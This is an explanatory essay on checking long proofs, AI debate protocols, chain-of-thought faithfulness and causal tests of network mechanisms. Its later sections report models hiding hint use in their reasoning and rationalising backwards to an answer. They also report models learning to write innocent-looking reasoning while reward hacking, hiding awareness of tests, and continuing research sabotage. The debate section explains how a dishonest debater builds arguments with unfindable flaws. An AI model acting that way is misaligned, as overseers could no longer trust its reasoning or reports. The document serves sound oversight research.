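A proof may also be checked without anyone understanding it. Philosophers have discussed this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always been able to survey their proofs, but nobody could survey this one because a computer had worked through so many cases. He concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment, which consisted of running a machine that people had reason to trust. In *The Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2006), Bradley Bassler called a proof locally surveyable if a person can follow each of its steps, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp it as a whole. Descartes was seeking global surveyability when he advised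 running through a chain of reasoning repeatedly.

Claude's paper on invariant subspaces is probably surveyable in both senses, at least for specialists. It is five pages long, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough of the construction. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes an even shorter result: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the model Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture with one explicit map, announced in a 216-character post. But a proof doesn't have to be enormous to be hard to follow. Quanta Magazine quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling a paper of nearly 100 pages, which Alpöge wrote using Claude, "so poorly written".

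The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme from the five pages on invariant subspaces. Alpöge and Claude wrote it as 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers have accepted it. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 200 days. Novaknown quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks: "I have no understanding of the proof, and nobody does." Still, Sutherland is more confident in it than in any other proof.

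Length alone doesn't explain the difference. The Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic, and nobody will read all of it either. But it follows the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed in the 1990s, so mathematicians already know its main parts and why they fit together. For the Riemann hypothesis, they are still working this out. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline, while Alpöge warns that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". As with the 10,000 features, a reader can confirm that everything combines correctly and still have no useful way to group it.

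Each of these proofs justifies a theorem, but none explains the model that found it. One could write a Lean proof that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, starting from two facts about Texas, and the kernel would accept it whether Claude had used those facts, taken the shortcut or guessed. A proof about Claude itself would have to include its weights in the statement being proved, and then small numerical errors can build up from step to step.

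### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Most arguments aren't written in Lean, and people often have to judge arguments too long to read in full. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge. As Barnes explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan, a long argument can be thought of as a tree. The answer rests on a few claims, which rest on further claims, down to leaves simple enough for a person to check. One debater defends the tree, and the other works down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable critic ends up at a sound leaf, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree after reading a single path.

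This only works if the critic can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems, with people in all the roles. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

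One of their examples uses only logic, where "if X, then Y" (written X ⇒ Y) is false only when X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and A ⇒ F. Together these imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false. If A is true, A ⇒ F is false, and if A is false, A ⇒ F is true.

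When the critic asks for support, the debater does the same thing again. With a new uncertain statement B, they defend A by asserting B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. With another, C, they defend A ⇒ F by asserting C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). The argument now has four leaves, and still only one is false:

| In fact | The false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
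| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

To find the false step, the critic would have to know whether A is true, and then whether B or C is. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, each 99.9 percent likely to be true. Checking 100 of them at random would give the critic about a 10 percent chance of finding the false one. If the errors were independent, an argument made of 1,024 such steps would be sound about 37 percent of the time. This argument is never sound because its errors are arranged in the worst possible way, with exactly one false step that could be anywhere.

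If A were the result of a hidden coin toss, a judge would ask what it had to do with F. Barnes and Christiano therefore advise choosing subclaims that are relevant to the question and sound like claims an honest debater would make. They could find such subclaims for every physics question they studied.

The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are long too. In the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up for comparison, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a leaf to side with the honest debater, a requirement they consider "probably unreasonable". They conclude that one can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

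They also say that an expert often knows an answer through experience and intuition, and has to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson. Even an honest debater's argument may therefore not be faithful to the reasoning that led to the answer.

Explanations of networks can have a similar problem even when no one is dishonest. When a replacement model predicts a different word from the original model, researchers know that some part of its attribution graph doesn't match the original, but they may not know which part.

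### Putting a price on doubt

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then challenges one subclaim's probability as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. When the splitting ends, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true.

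The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. At the last step, it gains the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and the estimator's probability if it has called the probability too low. Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 90 percent and add that they aren't all true, which fits with the main claim being false. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90 percent is too low, its expected gain is

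$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9) + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.9) = 0$$

In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims, and rewards the prover for correctly predicting the direction of any mismatch. If the estimator assigns a low probability to a true claim, its estimates must become inconsistent in some round or contradict the judge at the end. The rewards grow each round so that an honest prover recovers its earlier losses.

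For this to work, the prover's argument has to be stable. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define this with a number $\rho$. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, at every split and for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{the verdict on the main claim changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

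Their example of a stable claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, $\rho$ is 100, because a 1 percent error rate per step can make the chain fail every time if no two steps are ever wrong at once.

An honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim has an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$. For three rounds, $\rho^d$ is 64 with the drug studies and a million with the chain. An estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low even when the argument is obfuscated. How much more depends heavily on the number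 of subclaims per split, $q$, because the bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the splits have to be small.

An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected result shows that training should, on average, reward systems for answering correctly, but a judge can't use it to determine who is right in a particular debate.

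In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. One can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is recognising the honest arguments that look the same, and the protocol rejects those if they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where every step has to hold, and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

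Even then, the evidence has to be independent enough. With three independent pieces of evidence, each wrong 10 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three come from the same faulty source, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post, argues that such correlations can undermine the 2025 paper's method of making arguments stable by majority vote. The post's author doesn't work on debate and hadn't had it checked by anyone who does. The 2025 paper had already said that the protocol has no way to verify independence. The same problem arises in explaining a network. If three tests of the claim about Texas all use the same replacement model to identify the Texas features, they share its mistakes, even though they may look like separate evidence.

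## Whether a model's written reasoning steps are the ones it used

A chain of thought is an explanation that already comes in steps. A reasoning model (a language model that learned in training to write at length before answering) can produce hundreds of steps on a hard mathematics problem. Checking the explanation means finding out whether each step is valid and whether it had any effect on the answer.

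In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a school problem in which the validity of a written step does not show whether the model used it. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13, adds up the three sides and answers 30. Every step is valid, but this triangle appears in many textbooks, and if the model recalled the answer, deleting the line with the square root would not change it. Now suppose someone adds the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question, and the model copies it into its last step and gets its answer, 32, from that invalid step.

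### Checking that a step is valid

Developers mostly use other programs to check long chains of reasoning. One option is a process reward model, a network that learns to score each reasoning step. Training it requires scored examples, and human markers are expensive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe an automatic substitute. A second model continues the solution from each step eight times, and a step scores well if these attempts tend to end in the right answer. A grader trained on such scores learns to predict which steps lead to right answers, which is close to judging whether they are valid but not the same. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of the triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct 13 in a later line. If models usually recover from that slip, the line with the 16 could score well.

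The other option is to translate the steps into code or logic, so that a program can test them exactly, as the Lean kernel does with proofs. The hard part is translating loose prose. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model is still writing. At intervals, the system runs a copy of the model on the text so far and prompts it to list the current state of the problem, such as the moves made through a maze. A small program checks that state against the rules and returns true, false or unknown. If the result is false, the system discards whatever the model has written since that point and inserts a description of the error, and the model continues from there. After five corrections, the system stops without offering a solution. On a simulated telecom support desk with a written rulebook, this raised the share of tasks that the open model Qwen3-30B completed from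 32 to 87 percent.

In one version, a language model writes the rules in Lean, then programs that check moves against them, and then proofs that each program accepts exactly what its rule allows. A person has to read only the formal rules. But the proofs don't cover the copy of the model that picks the moves out of the prose. If that copy misreads a move, the program tests a path that the model never proposed. Bhat and colleagues exclude such errors from their guarantee.

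Sometimes one method can settle both validity and influence. In Faithful CoT, a model translates the question into a program, for example in Python, and an ordinary interpreter runs it to get the answer, so the answer depends on the written steps by construction. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that this works only for questions that can be put into symbols. The method also does not show why the model wrote that program rather than another.

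### Planted hints

When the reasoning is ordinary prose, researchers have to test what influenced the answer. The best-known way is to plant something that ought to sway the model and then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations never mentioned the position and gave other reasons for the choice.

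Later studies stated the hint in words. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked at cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of them, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging dependence on the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the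 difference.

Young also used a second method, which searches the reasoning for telltale phrases and puts the texts without any to a vote among three other models. The two methods gave quite different results for the same texts:

| What the hint told the model | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
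| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the hint that gives a professor's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 points. The search counts a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor to reach its answer. A model can easily mention an expert's opinion and then present its choice as independent work. A rate from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that the newer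 hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the newer judge used a broader definition.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones.

Many users see only the final answer with a short justification, which leaves out much more than the reasoning does. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint. In cases where the hint influenced the model, such words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4 percent of the time, in both texts 32.4 percent, in neither 11.8 percent, and only in the answer 0.5 percent. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B,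 they appeared in 93 percent of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers. The search is crude because its keywords include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can match by accident. Accidental matches are more likely in the reasoning, which is much longer than the answers, so the true gap may be smaller.

A hint test also covers only the factor the researcher planted. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may mention every hint and still fill the rest of its reasoning with steps that had no effect on its answer.

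### Shortened and corrupted reasoning

One can test whether a written step affected the answer by changing it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then had the models answer. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others, and larger models tended to depend on it less. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model explains why √144 is 12 and still answers 12 when experimenters delete the line "144 = 12 × 12".

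If deleting a line doesn't change the answer, the model may never have needed the line, or it may have used the line when it was there and found the answer another way when it was gone. Interpretability researchers call the second possibility the Hydra effect. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because the model may go wrong because the edited chain is unlike anything it would write, whether or not the edited step mattered. Barez and colleagues consider telling these cases apart an open problem.

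A reasoning step may help a model for reasons other than its meaning. Each token that a model writes gives the network another pass through its layers. Pfau and colleagues, whom Barez and colleagues cite, found that some models could solve problems they had failed before if they first produced meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Deleting a paragraph of reasoning therefore removes computation as well as content.

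Wang's position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) separates three explanations of why written reasoning improves answers: the content of the text, the extra computation, and the sequence of internal states that the network passes through. To show that the content causes the improvement, an experimenter would have to keep the amount of computation fixed, change what an intermediate step states, and see the answer change to match. Filler of the same length should also fail to produce the same benefit. Wang finds that most studies change several of these factors at once, and argues that the internal states are the best default explanation on current evidence. Wang makes an exception for systems that can't reach an answer without the written steps, such as those that pass a program to an interpreter.

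### Resampling from each step

Du and colleagues avoid edited text by having the model continue from its own words. They take a finished chain, cut it off after a given step, and let the model write on to a new answer 50 times. Then they count how often it arrives at the original answer, and repeat this after every step. If $s$ is the text up to some point and $a$ is the next step, the importance of the step is

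$$A(s,a) = P(\text{original answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{original answer} \mid s)$$

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of $a$. A step with an advantage of 0.3 makes the original answer 30 percentage points more likely, and a step with a negative advantage makes it less likely.

Their main example is a long attempt at a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model writes that the problem setup may contain an error and that it will check again. At step 305, it writes that the coordinates of a point A may be wrong. The first remark did not change the probability of the final answer, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent. A reader would probably give the two remarks the same weight.

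Most differences are much smaller than that, and 50 continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is one half, the measured share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

The difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 0.10, so in a chain of hundreds of steps, many would appear to matter by chance. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting jumps in the whole series of estimates, and call a step consequential if the jump has at least a 95 percent probability of exceeding 10 percentage points.

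They applied this to 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with ten responses to each from three small Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters). The models ran without their "thinking mode", in which they write much longer chains, though the smallest also ran with it on some problems. Without it, only around 2 percent of the smallest model's steps were consequential. Responses to the hardest problems nearly always contained at least one such step, while many responses to easy ones had none. In wrong responses, the consequential step was most often the statement of the final answer. The model often seems to have come up with the wrong answer at the end, without earlier steps leading to it.

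A step can have no advantage and still be necessary. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" in all 50 continuations, the line adds nothing to the probability of "Austin", because the model would have written it anyway, but the model might fail without it. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression that a model evaluates part by part. They defend their measure as a way to find the steps that turned a response towards its answer, which is most useful on problems that the model only sometimes solves.

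The distinction affects one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24 to 61 percent. They take this to mean that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the probability at the start is the probability that the model will succeed after writing out its reasoning. A model that needed every line of its working, and reliably got it right, would produce the same numbers.

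They also combined resampling with a planted hint. The smallest model, in thinking mode, read 100 accounts of everyday disputes and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. A hint that the writer was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37 to 95 percent. It also lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 percent. A chain could therefore pass the usual test by mentioning the hint, even though none of its steps affected the answer.

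### Whether a reader can find the steps that mattered

Identifying the important steps by reading the text would avoid the heavy computation of resampling every step. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. Four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, rated the steps in the smallest model's responses, and the researchers measured how well each ranking placed the important steps at the top. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02.

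No judge could score 1, because the labels come from noisy estimates. To find the highest realistic score, or noise ceiling, Du and colleagues ranked the steps using half of the continuations and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. The ceiling was roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Larger judges did better than smaller ones and better than chance, but the best reached only about a ninth of the ceiling on five benchmarks and a sixth on the other.

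The researchers then trained the same four models for the task. On responses that ended in a wrong answer, these trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling. When they picked only the top 0.5 percent of steps, 55 to 60 percent of their choices were consequential. On responses that ended in a right answer, they scored 0.065 to 0.10, and 8 to 16 percent of their top choices were consequential. Wrong responses may have been easier partly because the consequential step was often the final answer, which is easy to spot.

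The readers were fairly small models. A stronger one might do better, though the largest trained critic did about as well as the smallest. Even a reader that understood the geometry perfectly could fail to judge how much a remark about point A matters, because that depends on how often the model would have found the error without the remark, and the text contains only one attempt.

These results complicate the use of step-level graders to explain a model. A grader may correctly judge whether a step is valid but give little evidence of whether the answer depended on it.

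### What an omission proves

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought can't serve as an explanation of a model without further verification. They call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how those factors led to the answer. This requires that the answer depends on the steps, that nothing important is missing, and that the reasoning is sound. The last requirement can conflict with the others because, as Barez and colleagues admit, a model can reason unsoundly, and an accurate account of its reasoning would then have to be unsound too.

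Their main worry is how people use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought from excerpts. It classified 21.7 percent as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's real computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

According to Barez and colleagues, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests make models look less faithful than they are. No explanation lists every cause, and a text that omits a hint may still describe steps the model took. Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful text can leave out a lot, but reply that any notable unfaithfulness is dangerous.

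How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants to learn how a model calculated the third side of a triangle doesn't need to know about the hint, but someone who asks why the model chose option C does if it would have chosen B without the hint. Hint tests count only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the omissions they detect are usually ones an auditor would want to know about.

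Some written reasoning is false as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. An analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would produce 4. Someone who read only the derivation would wrongly conclude that the model had found 0.8 first and used it to reach 4.

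The stronger reply to Barez and colleagues is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps. If it has to store intermediate results in the text, the text is part of the computation, and a monitor that reads it has a good chance of detecting what the model is doing. Emmons and colleagues argued this in a 2025 paper on models that try to evade monitors. A harmful plan with many steps would be hard to carry out without leaving traces. Baker and colleagues found in the same year that reading the reasoning could expose reward hacking, in which a model games its score without doing the task.

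Barez and colleagues accept much of this, and recommend that people continue to use the text for monitoring. They would judge faithfulness task by task, since the same model might need its written reasoning to solve one problem but not another. Monitoring also requires less than explanation. A monitor succeeds if one sentence reveals a plan to cheat, even if the other 200 had no effect. Finding that plan doesn't show that the other sentences correctly describe how the model reached its answer.

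### Signs that the text leaves out more

Training also affects how useful the written reasoning is. Baker and colleagues found that when a monitor's rating of the reasoning was part of the reward, models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

For Anthropic's models, the evidence mainly concerns whether a model treats a situation as a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 reasons at significant rates about being graded and doesn't always put this into words. A copy of the same report, *claude fable 5*, adds that its reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, appears to be more aware of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readouts of its activations linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit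 transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The 43 percent includes cases where the model also wrote that it was probably in a test, so it doesn't show how much the text left out.

*excerpts and notes on mythos model card* gives a more direct comparison for the older Mythos Preview, from a test in which models take over work that already contains small acts of sabotage against research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 percent. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions were much more likely to contradict its written reasoning.

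Some newer models are more open than older ones, however. In Young's hint tests, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged more hints than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged more than the older QwQ-32B. The reports on Claude models come from tests that measure different things, so they don't yet establish a trend. Baker and colleagues did show that a model's reasoning can become less informative while its developers are trying to improve its behaviour.

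### Models that reason in activations

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, don't write out their reasoning. They feed the last layer's activation back in as the next input without first converting it to a word. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, each of which takes six of these latent steps before answering. They built both on GPT-2 Small and on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Both designs learn from written solutions. Coconut starts training with written steps and replaces them one at a time with latent ones.

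Dilgren and Wiegreffe first cut the silent reasoning short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no silent steps. Earlier papers had argued that Coconut solves such puzzles by using these steps to search many paths in parallel. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer with or without silent steps, both ways were about equally accurate. The advantage others had seen probably came from the training, and an explanation of the silent steps on these puzzles would have explained something the model didn't need.

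On arithmetic problems, however, the models needed at least some of the steps. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model must find the total time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the calculation that normally picks the next word, applied it to each silent step, and listed the ten closest tokens in the model's vocabulary. In the Coconut model based on GPT-2, 3 and 10 appeared at one step and 30 at the next. Then 5 and 8 appeared at a later step, followed by 40, and the last step gave the correct answer, 70.

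When the models answered correctly, a search that could also use numbers from the question found a complete expected solution in 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. These matches could have been coincidences, since the search had ten tokens per step to work with. To check, the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. Even with five of these to choose from, they found a match in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. When the model answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24 to 36 percent of the time, but a wrong one was usually represented more strongly.

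This method requires knowing the solution in advance. When nobody knows it, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess which calculation a silent step might represent, then test the guess by changing the question. If the step that gives 30 stands for 3 × 10, it should give 40 when Carmen solves four crosswords. They tried three changes for every step, on 460 problems. For the Coconut model based on GPT-2, they could assemble a full chain in 93 percent of the correctly answered problems if each step had to pass one of the three tests, and in 67 percent if it had to pass all three. The success rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers. It was also up to 49 points lower for the larger Coconut model, so a design that is readable at one size may not be at another.

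These models are tiny by current standards, and they may be readable only because they learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model trained to reason silently from the start might be much harder to decode. Still, changing the questions is a better test than examining the decoded numbers alone, because it can expose a wrong guess about a step.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded chains from the models but don't claim that the models used them. Changing the number of crosswords changes the whole computation, including any other route to the answer, so the test shows that the silent step tracks 3 × 10 but not that the final 70 depends on it. Testing that dependence would require changing the 30 inside the network while keeping the question the same, then checking whether the answer changes.

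## Testing proposed steps inside the network by intervention

Changing the 30 in the crossword problem (30 + 40 = 70) is a useful test only if the claim about it identifies a place in the network and what the numbers there stand for, and implies what the network will answer if they change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this requirement into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which covers only causal explanations that evidence could refute. But most studies have used ad hoc tests, according to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024).

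### Removing a part

Ablation is the crudest intervention: the experimenter removes the contribution of one part of the network and sees whether the output gets worse. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* compares three ways to do this. Zero ablation sets the part's activations to 0. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Resampling ablation replaces them with the part's activations on a different, randomly chosen input.

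Suppose a part outputs 10 on prompts that start with "Fact:" and 20 on all others, and the later layers only work properly with numbers in that range. Setting the output to 0 would ruin the answer to the Dallas prompt, even though the word "Fact" has nothing to do with the capital of Texas. Replacing it with the average might also cause trouble, because the later layers never receive that value in normal use. Resampling still gives them 10 or 20 and removes only the connection between that number and the current prompt. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers resampling because it best fits what people usually mean when they call a part unimportant, which is that it carries no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that the network would run just as well without it.

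A study by Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that existing scores for a circuit's faithfulness are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. So if researchers report that a circuit preserves 90 percent of a model's performance, a reader also needs to know what they replaced the rest of the model with.

Even a clear result can have more than one explanation. If removing part of the network stops it from answering "Austin", that part might represent Texas, or it might only represent that the next word is a name. If removing the part changes nothing, another part may have compensated for its absence.

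### Copying a value from another run

Activation patching is more informative. The experimenter runs the network on a second input, chosen for the purpose, and copies some of its activations into the first run. For the crossword problem, the second input could be a problem with four crosswords and two sudokus, which take 50 minutes in total. The experimenter copies the activation that supposedly stands for the crossword time, and the network's answer to the original problem then depends on what the activation really stands for:

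| What the copied activation stands for | Answer after the copy |
|---|---|
| The time for the crosswords, as claimed | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| The total time | 50 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 70 |

Ablation would probably make the answer wrong whether the activation represented the crossword time or the total, so ablation couldn't show which one it represented.

An interchange intervention is a patch of this kind, made together with the same change in the proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small program and runs it on the original input $x$, but gives one variable $v$ the value it has on the second input $x'$. In the network, they replace the activations $h$ that supposedly hold this variable with the ones from $x'$. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network $N$ and the program $A$ then give the same answer:

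$$\text{IIA} = P_{x,x'}\big[\,N(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')) = A(x;\ v \leftarrow v(x'))\,\big]$$

A score of 1 means the network and the program agreed after every swap. But the score is useful only if the pairs of problems are well chosen. If both problems have three crosswords, the program's variable doesn't change, and a patch that did nothing would pass.

Researchers also have to propose the algorithm and where in the network it might be. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss a structure in the network. A later method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find the location, but people still have to propose the algorithm.

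### Causal abstraction

The relation that these experiments test has a general definition. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening in the network and then translating the result gives the same thing as translating the intervention and making it in the algorithm. In symbols,

$$\tau\big(N(x;\ i)\big) = A\big(x;\ \omega_\tau(i)\big)$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $N(x; i)$ and $A(x; \cdot)$ now stand for all the internal values of a run, not only the answer. The map $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's variables, and $\omega_\tau$ translates interventions on the network into matching interventions on the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the full conditions, based on work by Beckers and Halpern. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network,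 and every permitted intervention on the algorithm must correspond to one on the network. The strong version permits all interventions on the algorithm.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons. Since networks often spread a feature over many neurons, researchers usually describe a layer in new coordinates first. A reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, turns the activations into these coordinates. The experimenter replaces only the coordinates that hold the variable, then uses $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations, and the network continues its computation from there. Most researchers use a linear $\phi$, such as a rotation, because they assume that networks store features as directions, but the definition allows any reversible function.

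### Scrubbing a whole hypothesis

Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between the two. The method makes every replacement that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right.

In Redwood Research's example, a network reads three numbers and classifies them as true or false. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D combines the two checks with an "or". The third number and another part, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. If the numbers are 5, 6 and 7, part A can take its activation from a run on 8, 0 and 4, because 8 is also greater than 3. Part B can't use that run, because 0 is not greater than 3, but it can use a run on 1, 9 and 2. Part C can use any run. The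 algorithm works backwards from the output and makes such replacements along every path, each time with new random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well with these replacements as without them.

Redwood Research used the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In its account, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Researchers can start with a vague hypothesis of this kind and make it more specific, testing it again at each stage.

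A vague hypothesis also passes easily, because it permits few replacements. The method only tests whether the network treats two inputs alike when the hypothesis does. A claim that part A checks whether the first number is 3 or less would sort the inputs into the same two groups and permit the same replacements at A. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

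### From Dallas to Sacramento

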